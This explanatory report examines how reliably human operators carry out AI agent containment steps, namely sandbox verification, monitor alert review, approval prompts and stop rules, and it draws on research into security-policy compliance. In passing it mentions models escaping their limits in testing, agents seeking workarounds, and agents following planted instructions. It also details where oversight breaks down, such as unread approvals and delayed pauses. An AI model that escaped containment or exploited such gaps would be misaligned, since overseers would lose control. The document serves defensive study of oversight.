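# Will human operators follow AI monitoring, sandboxing and approval procedures?

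## What containment procedures ask people to do

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers. While a chatbot returns text for a person to read, an agent asked to fix a bug will open the files, edit them, run the program, read the error message and try again, sometimes for hours before anyone looks at the result. Two widely used coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In an account of how its staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) observed that such agents now run commands and operate development tools, "tasks that previously required direct human execution".

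Companies limit what agents can do because an agent working with a developer's access can delete or publish whatever the developer can. It may misread the request, follow hostile instructions planted in a web page, or finish the job by means nobody wanted. OpenAI pointed out in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that persistence on long tasks gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. AI companies reported in 2026 that models had escaped their limits during testing, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

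Some limits on an AI agent are purely technical. Others depend on a containment procedure, a required human step meant to keep the agent within its limits. An operator is anyone whose job includes such a step, such as an engineer, on-call responder, alert reviewer or developer. How well containment works therefore depends partly on how reliably operators set up and verify the agent's environment, judge alerts, approve or refuse actions, and stop a run.

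### Setting up and verifying a sandbox

A sandbox is a computing environment that isolates an agent from outside systems. A developer who starts a coding agent on a laptop gets most of the sandbox ready-made. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can write only inside the current project folder. The developer can run a test command to see what the sandbox blocks, and administrators can impose settings that users cannot override.

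People who test new models have much more to do. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic set out what it asks of every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and what it now does itself. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the interface through which the model operates. The access keys should stay outside the sandbox. Someone should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

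To prepare, evaluators should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person should supervise this exercise closely, ideally with all of it running inside a second sandbox. Evaluators should confirm that the test is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for workarounds. They should also write the limits into the agent's prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claiming that no internet access exists, which may turn out to be false.

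People are tempted to skip this task mostly because it delays their work. An engineer with a test ready to run sees no immediate benefit from checking an environment that was fine yesterday. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic called sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. The burden is larger on a research cluster, where stricter isolation brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

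### Judging flags from a monitor

A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's activity and raises alerts. A flag is an alert that a person has to judge. Agents produce far more activity than people could read, so people see only what several layers of software pass on to them. Anthropic described one such system, for agents its own employees use, in an April 2026 risk report. Automated monitors read the records, a second stage removes common false positives and summarizes the rest, and researchers then review about 50 trajectories a week by hand. A trajectory is the record of what an agent did during a task. Fifty a week is ten per working day, but each record can be long because Anthropic's staff often give these agents tasks that last an hour or a day.

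When security software on an OpenAI employee's computer reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI triage agent collects the original request, Codex's actions, the approvals and any blocked network requests. According to OpenAI, the triage agent sends its analysis to the security team, which has to decide whether the activity was expected, a benign mistake or something that warrants escalation. Doing this properly means checking the analysis against the logs, because a reviewer who reads only the summary is mostly repeating the triage agent's judgement.

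In most of these cases nobody is waiting for the answer, so other work always looks more urgent. People also have a lot of discretion. At Anthropic, staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal chat and then decide how much effort an investigation deserves. They are less likely to pursue rare failures with no clear path to a major incident. This is a sensible way to ration time, but it depends heavily on somebody's first impression of how serious a flag is.

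The timing of human review also varies. The researchers who read 50 trajectories a week see actions after they have happened. Anthropic has since added a classifier to its evaluations, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect. It blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person, who then judges the stopped run.

### Answering approval prompts

An approval prompt requires the agent's user, typically a developer, to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Codex usually prompts for approval before doing something outside the sandbox. The user can approve the one action or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. With the second option, a single click covers actions that nobody has seen yet. Claude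 Code can also present a whole plan for approval before it edits anything.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says developers are asked to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. The agent sits idle until the developer answers, so reviewing each request carefully delays the work. The expected result is what Anthropic's engineers call approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

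A developer who reviews a command properly reads it, works out what it would change and compares that with the original request. Anthropic's automated reviewer checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and a person could reasonably check for the same things.

Fewer of these prompts now reach a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and Anthropic began making this the default in August 2026. Codex offers a similar reviewer as an option. The decisions left to people are probably rarer and harder than before. Claude Code returns to manual approval when its reviewer has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Users can also write rules that force a prompt. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure,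 the live systems that customers depend on.

### Applying a stop rule

A stop rule specifies in advance when operators must halt a run. OpenAI published an unusually exact one in August 2026. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to establish "conclusively" that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

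For models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, this monitoring is mandatory during evaluations with tools and during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts). For Astra, a stronger model, it covers every use with tools. If highest-priority alerts are rare, the people paged to respond will get little practice.

The rule's main strength is that responders must justify continuing, rather than prove that something is wrong, so a flag that is probably false still requires a pause once the half hour is up. But the people on call must quickly reach a judgement about an expensive training run, possibly at night, and some of them belong to the research team whose work will stop. A tired group could convince itself that it has "conclusively" settled the question when it has not. The half hour also starts only when the alert is issued, which OpenAI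 aims to do within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the run.

Anthropic instead asks its outside evaluators to have the monitor itself end the exercise and alert a person when a run goes outside its declared scope. People then decide only whether to start again.

### Three ways a step can fail

An operator can skip a step, as when a team starts an evaluation without verifying the sandbox. An operator can also perform a step without paying attention, such as by approving a command before reading it. Even a careful operator can get a step wrong, as a reviewer might after reading an entire trajectory and mistaking an attempt to reach a forbidden system for ordinary troubleshooting.

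Some of these failures are easier to detect than others. A log will show that a verification is missing. An inattentive approval looks the same in the log as a careful one, though a response within half a second strongly suggests inattention. A mistake made despite careful review can be detected only if somebody knows the right answer.

Skipping some steps is also more dangerous than skipping others. An agent in Manual mode waits for an answer, so ignoring its prompt delays the work but lets nothing through. If an operator doesn't read a flag or verify a sandbox, the agent keeps running.

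### Errors, violations, workarounds and sabotage

A missed step can be an error or a violation. An error is an unintended departure from a rule, caused by a slip, a memory lapse or a misunderstanding. A violation is deliberate, but usually not meant to cause harm. Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the HSA, describes violations as "mostly motivated by a desire to complete the task" in *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*.

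The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in hazardous industries, divided violations further in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*. People commit routine violations to save effort, and these are common where an organization rarely punishes violations or rewards compliance. Reason compares them to the muddy track that walkers make across a city park when they ignore the architect's paths. Optimizing violations serve personal goals unrelated to the task, such as excitement or relief from tedium. For example, a ship's officer on a dull voyage may sail close to another vessel to show off skilled handling.

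Situational violations come from defects in the workplace. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some couplings were so short that they could be connected only while the buffers were compressed, so shunters had to break the rule to join those wagons. Reason's explanation was that each accident adds a prohibition to the rule book, which reduces the range of permitted actions without changing what the job requires. AI companies wrote many new containment rules in the summer of 2026 and could create the same problem. Reason also noted that situational violations tend to become habits once people find that breaking the rule is easier.

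A workaround is an unofficial way of getting work done that skips or weakens a required step, whether or not the person using it knows that it breaks a rule. Sabotage, which Reason called malicious circumvention, differs from all of these because the person wants to cause damage.

The examples below are invented. In each, an engineer at an AI company should verify a sandbox before an overnight evaluation.

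| Kind of departure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Error | The engineer takes a phone call halfway through the checklist, comes back and starts the run without the last check. |
| Routine violation | The team verifies the sandbox on Mondays and relies on that result all week, as it has for months. |
| Optimizing violation | A bored engineer skips the check to see whether the whole test suite can start in under five minutes, and posts the time in the team chat. |
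| Situational violation | The verification tool does not work on the new cluster, the results are due in the morning, and the engineer goes ahead. |
| Workaround | Someone writes a script that copies last week's verification into the launch form, so that the system accepts the run. |
| Sabotage | An engineer who wants the agent to reach outside systems leaves the network open on purpose. |

A reminder on the screen might prevent the error. It would do nothing about the broken tool.

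Containment can also fail when people follow the procedure. Reason used the term "mistaken compliance" for following a rule that is wrong for the situation. For example, an engineer who follows an outdated checklist, and so verifies an environment that the evaluation no longer uses, has complied fully without containing the AI.

### Compliance rate and catch rate

The compliance rate is the share of occasions on which operators carry out a required step. The catch rate is the share of dangerous cases that a check detects. Suppose a developer receives 100 approval prompts in a day, 99 for harmless actions and one for an action that would delete a customer database. If the developer answers every prompt and approves every action, the compliance rate is 100% and the catch rate is zero.

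- Compliance rate: 100 prompts answered out of 100, or 100%.
- Catch rate: 0 dangerous actions refused out of 1, or 0%.

The developer also gave the right answer 99% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure when dangerous requests are rare. A high catch rate can also mislead, because someone who refused all 100 requests would catch every dangerous action but get no work out of the agent. Reports of the catch rate should therefore include the share of harmless actions refused.

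Protection depends on both the compliance rate and the detection rate. If operators perform a check 90% of the time, and it detects half of the dangerous cases when performed, it stops 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of dangerous cases. Perfect compliance would raise that only to 50%, while improving detection to 80%, with compliance still at 90%, would raise it to 72%. This calculation assumes that operators skip the check no more often when danger is present. That may be optimistic, since a team that skips verification on a rushed night could easily be doing its riskiest run that night.

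### What each kind of evidence can measure

Surveys measure what people say they do or intend to do, and the attitudes associated with it. They can suggest why someone would break a rule, but they provide little evidence of how often people do. Diary studies follow the same people from day to day, so they can link a broken rule to that day's workload. Interviews and written scenarios show how people justify breaking rules.

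Catch rates mostly have to come from experiments. In ordinary work, dangerous cases are too rare to give a reliable rate, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. An experimenter who plants the cases knows exactly how many there were, but the setting is artificial and participants may have little at stake. Observers in a workplace can measure compliance under real conditions, though people may behave better than usual when they know someone is watching.

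Usage records from AI tools cover enormous numbers of real decisions and can show what share of prompts users approved and how that share changes over time. But an approval rate doesn't measure how often users followed the procedure or how often they caught dangerous actions, and the records rarely show which approved actions were dangerous. Incident reports show, often in great detail, how a procedure failed when it mattered. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody writes a report when the same shortcut does no harm.

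## Surveys: do sanctions, norms and inconvenience predict compliance?

Most research on why employees break security rules relies on questionnaires. The rules usually concern passwords, USB sticks or private use of the internet at work. Like containment procedures, these rules take time to follow, and on most days skipping them would do no harm.

### How a compliance survey works

In these surveys, researchers ask a few hundred employees to rate statements, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some statements concern punishment, such as "If I violate the security policy, it is likely that someone will find out" in *Between Habit and Control* (Pfaff, Rampold and colleagues, 2024). Others cover what colleagues expect, how much trouble the rule causes, and whether the employee follows it or intends to.

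Researchers average each person's answers on a topic into a score, then calculate the correlation between scores, which measures how closely they rise and fall together. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is 25% for a correlation of 0.5.

### What three theories predict

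Deterrence theory holds that people refrain from an offence when they expect punishment to be certain, severe and quick. *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research* (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2022) traces it to Hobbes, Beccaria and Bentham. Information systems researchers borrowed it from criminology in the 1980s. The theory predicts that engineers will verify a sandbox more reliably if they expect to be caught skipping a check and severely punished soon afterwards.

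In its simplest form, the theory multiplies the penalty by the chance of incurring it. A 2% chance of losing a $5,000 bonus is an expected cost of $100, and doubling either number makes it $200. By this arithmetic, a company could discourage shortcuts equally well by checking more often or punishing more harshly. Surveys can help show whether employees treat the two as interchangeable.

In the theory of planned behaviour, as *The impact of an employee's psychological contract breach on compliance* (2023) summarizes it, a person's intention to do something depends mainly on their attitude to it, the social pressure to do it, and self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they can do it. An engineer who thinks verification is pointless, works in a team that never does it and doesn't understand the tool is unlikely to intend to verify anything.

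Protection motivation theory, which originally dealt with threats to health, holds that people decide whether to protect themselves by making two assessments, which *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (2024) calls threat appraisal and coping appraisal. Threat appraisal concerns how likely and how serious the harm is. Coping appraisal concerns whether the precaution works, whether the person can carry it out, and how much time and effort it takes. The theory therefore predicts that operators will skip a step if it is slow or if they believe it would not stop an agent.

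The theories are compatible but suggest different remedies. A company guided by deterrence theory would invest in audits and penalties, while one guided by protection motivation theory would make the required step faster and explain what it prevents.

### What 25 studies found

*Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) combined 25 quantitative studies of compliance with security policies. It sorted 105 measured factors into 17 categories and calculated each category's average correlation with compliance, corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires. The table lists eleven of the categories, and its last column is the square of the correlation.

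| Factor | What the employee judges | Correlation with compliance | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Whether complying is a good thing | 0.571 | 33% |
| Personal norms | Whether the behaviour is right | 0.543 | 29% |
| Normative beliefs | Whether people who matter expect it | 0.536 | 29% |
| Detection certainty | Whether management would detect a violation | 0.411 | 17% |
| Response efficacy | Whether the precaution works | 0.398 | 16% |
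| Self-efficacy | Whether they are able to do it | 0.384 | 15% |
| Threat severity | How bad a security failure would be | 0.336 | 11% |
| Response cost | How burdensome the step is | −0.331 | 11% |
| Resource vulnerability | How likely a threat is | 0.178 | 3% |
| Punishment severity | How harsh the penalty would be | 0.111 | 1% |
| Rewards | Whether complying brings rewards | 0.048 | 0.2% |

Detection certainty is associated with about 17% of the variation in compliance, and punishment severity with about 1%. Across all predictors, the shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. For example, someone who approves of a rule often has colleagues who also approve of it.

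Managers have the least influence over the factors that best predict compliance. Cram and colleagues pointed out that attitudes and norms belong largely to the individual, while rewards and punishments, the usual tools of management, are among the weakest predictors.

This ranking changes when the rule is specific. About half of the studies covered security policy in general, and the rest covered a particular duty, such as updating anti-virus software or making backups.

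| Factor | General policies | Specific policies |
|---|---|---|
| Normative beliefs | 0.631 | 0.198 |
| Detection certainty | 0.452 | 0.259 |
| Punishment severity | 0.286 | 0.044 |
| Response efficacy | 0.322 | 0.463 |
| Response cost | −0.317 | −0.371 |

Verifying a sandbox is a specific duty, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to containment. In that column, the inconvenience of the step and the belief that it works correlate more strongly with compliance than detection or social expectations do. One explanation Cram and colleagues offer is that detailed rules make people think harder about how inconvenient a step is and whether it works. The evidence is thin, though, because each category drew on an average of only six papers before the split, and only the falls for norms, detection and punishment are statistically significant.

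### Does severity matter after all?

Two years later, the same researchers, Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, published *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, a much larger analysis covering 95 papers and 401 measured factors. Punishment severity appears to matter much more in this analysis than in the earlier one. According to *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an online appendix that lists 53 publications, the 2019 analysis found correlations between 0.30 and 0.50 for both detection certainty and punishment severity.

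The results probably differ partly because the two analyses covered different behaviour. The 2017 analysis left out studies of computer abuse and misuse, while the 2019 one covered noncompliance as well as compliance. The threat of a harsh penalty seems to work better against malicious behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) pooled 35 studies with 10,547 observations and analysed malicious and non-malicious behaviour separately. The correlation for severity was 0.242 for non-malicious behaviour, such as failing to lock a workstation, and 0.403 for partly or wholly malicious behaviour, such as unauthorized access or software theft.

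Their explanation is that someone planning a theft weighs costs and benefits, while someone who leaves a workstation unlocked often does not. Most of the violations that matter for containment are like leaving a workstation unlocked.

But the 2017 figure for severity was probably also too low. It came from only six effect sizes, which varied far more than chance would explain. In studies of compliance alone, Trang and Brendel found a correlation of 0.281. For ordinary, well-meaning staff, severity is therefore probably associated with about 6% of the variation in reported compliance rather than 1%.

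Certainty still comes out ahead in the settings that most resemble an operator's work, but by less than the 2017 table suggests:

- Across all 35 studies, the correlation was 0.332 for the certainty of formal punishment and 0.289 for its severity, with overlapping margins of error.
- For non-malicious behaviour, it was 0.360 for certainty and 0.242 for severity.
- In countries where people are less accepting of unequal power, including the United States and Germany, it was 0.291 for certainty and 0.256 for severity, which is hardly a difference.

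The speed of punishment had the weakest correlation, 0.219, based on only four studies. National culture made a larger difference than any of these contrasts. In countries where people more readily accept unequal power, such as China and South Korea, the correlation for certainty of punishment was 0.560.

The newest meta-analysis, *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, combined 183 studies to compare formal controls with informal ones, meaning the norms of a work group and the employee's own standards. Informal controls were generally more effective, and their effect was stable across settings. The effect of formal controls varied with national culture, how specific the policy was and how researchers measured behaviour. Formal controls also worked indirectly, by influencing what employees came to regard as normal. An audit may therefore be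 useful partly because it leads a team to see the audited step as a real part of the job.

The University of Jyväskylä's *Informal Controls Outperform Formal Controls in Organizational Information Security Management* (2026), a summary of Liu's dissertation, reports that threats of punishment increased both capitulation and resistance among employees. Capitulation was associated with more compliance, and resistance with less. Threats produced more capitulation and less resistance when employees considered the policy legitimate.

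### What the answers can't establish

All of these correlations depend heavily on self-reports. Of the 53 publications in *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, 49 used only self-reported data.

One consequence is common-method bias, a false or inflated correlation that arises because the same person answers all the questions in the same way at the same time. Some people agree with almost any statement. Others want to look conscientious, so they rate the rule as sensible, their colleagues as supportive and themselves as compliant. If such habits accounted for 20% of the variation in each of two sets of answers, the answers would have a correlation of 0.20 even if the things being measured were unrelated. That is about as large as some of the correlations for severity and speed.

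The problem is probably worst for the factors at the top of the 2017 table. "Complying is a good thing" and "I intend to comply" are nearly the same statement, so it isn't surprising that people who agree with one agree with the other. Questions about detection are somewhat better because they concern the employer rather than the respondent.

Intending to comply is also different from complying. In the 2017 set, 21 studies measured whether people intended to comply and 5 measured whether they said they did, with one study doing both. Cram and colleagues called the second measure "actual compliance", but it relied on people's own answers to items that were typically like "I comply with the policy", which nobody checked against their behaviour.

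For some factors, the correlation depends on whether studies measured intended or reported compliance. For rewards, it was −0.274 in the three papers on intended compliance and 0.193 in the three on reported compliance. The overall figure of 0.048 is an average of these opposite results, so it isn't good evidence that rewards have no effect.

Detection certainty could predict behaviour much less well than it predicts intention. If it correlates at 0.41 with intention, intention correlates at 0.5 with behaviour, and detection certainty affects behaviour only through intention, then its correlation with behaviour is 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.2. It would then account for about 4% of the variation in behaviour, compared with 17% of the variation in intention. The 0.5 is illustrative, but any imperfect correlation between intention and behaviour would bring detection certainty's correlation with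 behaviour below 0.41.

Measures of intention also miss errors. An engineer who forgets the last check after a phone call intended to do it, and a developer who approves commands without reading them may sincerely report following the procedure. Pfaff and colleagues planned a study that would avoid some of this problem. Participants would answer eight work emails, four of which ask for something the policy forbids, such as sharing a password, and the researchers would score each reply as compliant or not. Half of the design concerns time pressure, but this scoring would improve research on any question about compliance.

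Even an accurate correlation wouldn't show what causes what. If the members of a team all say that violations get noticed and that they comply, they may comply because they fear being noticed. But a well-run team may have both careful managers and a verification tool that works, and the tool could account for most of the compliance. Behavior could also shape the belief, since an engineer who has skipped a check for six months without consequence has learned that nobody notices.

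Results in this field often weaken once researchers account for other factors. In a 2011 survey of 602 people, Son found small positive correlations between compliance and both the certainty and the severity of punishment. According to *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, neither had a statistically significant effect once the model included whether employees considered the policy legitimate and shared the organization's values. Another survey, from 2010, found the same when the model included the justifications people give themselves.

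### The case against deterrence research

Siponen and colleagues reviewed 84 articles that applied deterrence theory to information systems. Of the 67 that tested the theory, 26 (39%) supported it, 27 (40%) partly supported it and 14 (21%) did not support it. Partial support could mean, for instance, that the certainty of sanctions had an effect but their severity did not.

Their more serious complaint is that most of this research never tested the theory properly. Surveys commonly ask whether the respondent would face "severe" sanctions without defining "severe", so one person may picture dismissal and another an unpleasant email. They rarely establish whether employees know which acts are punishable. They are usually run only once, although people's expectations change as they see what happens to rule-breakers. They seldom separate general deterrence (learning from others' punishment) from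 specific deterrence (learning from one's own). Among the 84 articles, Siponen and colleagues found only one field experiment on how punishment affected actual violations.

Small samples may explain why some studies found no significant effect, but this is only a limited defense of the theory. A study with 100 respondents would detect a real correlation of 0.2 only about half the time. However, the studies that Trang and Brendel pooled had about 300 respondents on average, and a study of that size would detect the same correlation more than 90% of the time.

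The pooled results are better evidence that sanctions predict compliance. Trang and Brendel found that the certainty, severity and speed of sanctions all had average correlations with compliance clearly above zero, but that the effect varied greatly between settings. After allowing for sampling and measurement error, they estimated that the true correlation for severity lies between 0.04 and 0.54 in 80% of settings. So the mixed findings seem to reflect real differences between workplaces and rules, and an AI company can't assume that the average applies to it.

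Trang and Brendel also found no significant difference between studies that used hypothetical scenarios and those that asked about people's real situations. This does little to address worries about self-report, since the "behaviour-based" studies also mostly asked people about their own behaviour.

The critics also point out that if a company has never disciplined anyone for using public Wi-Fi, its employees have had no punishment to learn from, so finding no deterrent effect there is little evidence against the theory. For the same reason, Siponen and colleagues reject the claim that deterrence works only on malicious acts. A bank or a navy may punish a careless breach that a university would ignore, and staff at the bank or navy know this.

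A little evidence also comes from real behaviour. According to Siponen and colleagues, the one field experiment suggests that employees punished for falling for a phishing email learned to avoid the next one. A 2021 study of private internet use at work found that punishing violators changed the behaviour of unpunished colleagues, and that the effect lasted through the three months of data. However, the study had no control group, so something else could have caused the change.

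On balance, the critics are right that surveys have not shown how much punishment changes behaviour, though surveys have not shown that punishment is useless either.

### From office rules to AI operators

For operators, the chance of being noticed probably matters more than the size of the penalty. It predicts compliance only modestly better than severity does, and the evidence comes from self-reports about office rules, but the difference appears in the non-malicious settings closest to operators' work. People who skip a sandbox verification before an overnight run are more likely to be thinking that nobody will ask about it, and few are weighing a written warning against dismissal.

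AI companies may differ from the offices in these surveys. Many operators understand the danger better than an ordinary employee understands the purpose of a password rule, so the procedures should seem more legitimate to them. But their expertise could also make them more confident that a particular check is unnecessary. If the figures for specific policies also hold at AI companies, a company should shorten the verification and show engineers the faults that verification has caught before considering harsher penalties.

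The prospect of being noticed can only influence behaviour that others can detect. When a colleague asks the next morning about a missing verification, the person who skipped it learns that others notice the omission and expect the check to be done. But a careless approval looks the same in the log as a careful one, so neither a likely audit nor a heavy penalty gives a developer much reason to read the next command.

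## Diaries, scenarios and interviews: workload and self-justification

Unlike a one-time survey, a diary study can show whether the same engineer verifies the sandbox on a quiet day and skips it on a busy one.

### How often people admit to breaking rules

In *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 remote workers to report their stress and their compliance with security policies on each of ten workdays during the Covid-19 pandemic. At least once, 67% failed to comply fully. On average, they broke a rule in about one in 20 job tasks.

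This suggests a compliance rate of 95%, but the real rate was probably lower, because many tasks involve no security rule. If only five of a worker's 20 tasks involved one, a single violation would mean a compliance rate of 80%. Participants also couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed, as Posey and Shoss acknowledge.

The violations were probably clustered, too. If everyone had broken rules at the same 5% rate, independently from task to task, about 68% of people would have broken at least one within 22 tasks (1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68). Most people do more than 22 tasks in two weeks, so certain people or days must have accounted for a large share of the violations.

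People who knowingly broke a rule usually did so to get work done. The three most common reasons, which together accounted for 85% of knowing violations, were to do their own job better, to get something they needed and to help others with their work. A wish to cause harm accounted for 3%. The true figure for malice may be higher, since few people would admit it to a researcher, and one act of sabotage can do more damage than many shortcuts. But a company that worries only about sabotage will overlook most of the people who skip its procedures.

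About 18% of violations were attempts to help a coworker. The equivalent at an AI company might be an on-call reviewer who clears a flag quickly because a friend's evaluation can't restart until somebody does.

### Bad days and careless people

Posey and Shoss found that people were substantially more likely to knowingly break rules on days when they felt more stress. Sources of stress included family demands, the security policies themselves and fears about job security. Violations were also more likely when people worried that following a procedure would slow them down, make them work differently or make them feel constantly monitored.

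The worry about monitoring complicates the survey finding that people comply more when they expect others to notice violations, but both could be true. A colleague's question about a missing verification takes a minute, whereas software that watches someone's screen all day could irritate them constantly.

Daily diaries help researchers separate the effect of a stressful day from the effect of a careless personality. Suppose Ana reports high stress and breaks a rule on four days out of ten, while Ben reports low stress and breaks none. A single survey would show that stress and violations go together, but that may be because Ana is careless and also complains a lot. With a diary, researchers can compare Ana's stressful days with her calm ones. If all four violations fell on days when she was more stressed than usual, her personality can't explain the pattern, because it was the same throughout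 the fortnight. The same is true of her employer and, largely, of the way she answers questionnaires.

Events on the day could still mislead the researchers. A verification tool that breaks on Thursday could cause both the stress and the violation, in which case a calmer engineer would have skipped the check too. Someone in a bad mood may judge their own behaviour more harshly. Answering daily questions about compliance could also make people more careful.

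Errors are another gap, because diaries are a poor way to study them, though a reasonable way to study violations. Nasirpouri Shadbad (2021), in *Understanding Employee Non-Malicious Intentional and Unintentional Information Security Misbehaviors*, argued that researchers had not properly separated well-meant violations from errors.

### How large is the effect of a bad day?

*Understanding the Dynamic and Episodic Nature of Technostressors* surveyed 188 professionals at three companies in western China three times a day for two weeks. At 9 a.m. they rated how far technology was forcing them to work faster and longer, and how much it had intruded on the previous evening. At 4 p.m. they rated their exhaustion, and at 8 p.m. they reported that day's misuse of technology. Spacing out the questions makes it less likely that a passing mood affected all the answers, but the 9 a.m. ratings came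 before most of the day's work.

On days when people reported more overload, they were also more exhausted (within-person correlation 0.47). On days when they were more exhausted, they reported more misuse, but this link was much weaker (0.12), with exhaustion accounting for about 1% of the day-to-day variation in misuse.

In the full model, each extra point of overload on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.17 points more exhaustion, and each extra point of exhaustion with 0.12 points more misuse. Multiplying the two gives 0.02 points more misuse per point of overload, so an overloaded day made very little difference to misuse through exhaustion.

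The outcome was also much broader than breaking security rules. It included playing games at work and spreading rumours about colleagues, as well as unauthorized access to computers. Exhaustion might make people more likely to skip a tedious safety check than to gossip, but this study can't show that.

About 36% of the variation in misuse came from day-to-day changes within the same person, and the other 64% came from differences between people. Some of the 64% probably reflects differences in how candid people are. Even so, a company can't expect lighter workloads alone to make everyone equally reliable.

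Each extra point of overload went with 0.10 points more exhaustion among people who were confident with technology, compared with 0.25 among the less confident. This is encouraging for AI engineers, who presumably belong mostly to the confident group. They may still tire during long stretches of repetitive review, though, and observers in other workplaces have seen compliance fall over the course of a shift.

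### When the procedure causes the stress

Security procedures can themselves make a workday more stressful. *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements* (D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss, 2014) surveyed 539 employees about stress from overload, complexity and uncertainty in security requirements. An AI company could produce all three by sending a developer 100 approval prompts a day, writing sandbox instructions that only their author understands, and changing the rules every few weeks.

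In the survey, this kind of stress was associated with moral disengagement, meaning that people found ways to stop seeing a violation as wrong. People who did this more also reported more deliberate violations. D'Arcy and colleagues interpret moral disengagement as a way of coping with the unpleasant feeling when the requirement remains. The results are consistent with stress leading to disengagement and then to violations, but the survey can't establish that order.

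In a later study, D'Arcy and Paul Benjamin Lowry followed professionals at organizations across the United States from day to day. According to *Cranky employees more likely to violate cybersecurity policies* (2018), a University of Delaware summary, people in a better mood had a more positive attitude to security and were more likely to follow policy. Sometimes the policy itself had caused the bad mood, an effect the researchers called "backfiring". The summary gives no effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

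### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. Their decisions depended heavily on the burdens and benefits to them personally. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which their compliance declines. In effect, people have limited effort to give to security, and they ration it.

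Suppose an engineer will tolerate 30 minutes of containment work a day. Verifying a sandbox takes 15 minutes, and reading 60 approval prompts at ten seconds each takes another ten. The company then adds a daily 15-minute review of flags, which brings the total to 40 minutes. The engineer has to save ten minutes somewhere, and the easiest place is the approval prompts, because the log doesn't show whether anyone read them. Managers would see full compliance with the flag review and might never learn that it had weakened the approval step.

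Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest that people have a common budget of effort for these steps, but not to measure it. People may instead judge each step separately. If there is a common budget, shortening the sandbox verification should lead engineers to read approval prompts more carefully; otherwise, it should improve only the verification. An AI company could test this fairly easily by shortening the verification for half of its teams and planting a few obviously wrong requests among everyone's prompts.

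### Shadow security

Some people who abandon a procedure do nothing in its place, but many invent a substitute. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company and called these substitutes shadow security. In interviews of about 50 minutes each, the researchers asked employees about their experience of particular policies and did not press them to admit violations.

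Carelessness explains little of what participants described. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 47 said that following the rules slowed their work, and 53 had found that security tools blocked it. The table shows some of what participants did instead.

| Obstacle | What people did | Participants who mentioned it |
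|---|---|---|
| A slow or unreliable network connection | Kept working files on their own laptops | 12 |
| Long waits for access to a system | Used a colleague's account | 13 |
| Too many passwords to remember | Wrote them down and tried to protect the note | 37 |
| A security tool that blocked the task | Found another route, such as having the sender change the file type | 43 |

One new team member reportedly waited about four months for access and used other people's logins in the meantime. By the time his access arrived, he was about to leave. Another employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, deleted them afterwards, and admitted that this wasn't perfect.

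Substitutes like these protect against the dangers that employees understand. Deleting a file from a memory stick after a meeting helps if the stick is lost the next week, but not if it is lost on the way to the meeting. The same problem could be worse in AI containment. If the official verification tool fails on a new cluster, a team might check by hand that the agent can't open a public website and record the sandbox as verified. The team would sincerely believe it had done the important part, but its check would not reveal an open connection to the company's internal systems.

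Managers often decide which substitutes become normal. In the interviews, 57 people said they picked up security messages by talking with their manager or colleagues, and 62 said the company communicated too little. Yet the three managers who took part had received no security training. One participant described their approach as "not policy, my own best practice". A new engineer at an AI company will probably also learn from managers and colleagues which checks the team takes seriously, whatever the written procedure requires.

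Colleagues can also make people more likely to follow a rule. Twenty participants said coworkers' reminders or reactions made them more careful. One had a teammate who turned people's screens upside down if they left their computers unlocked.

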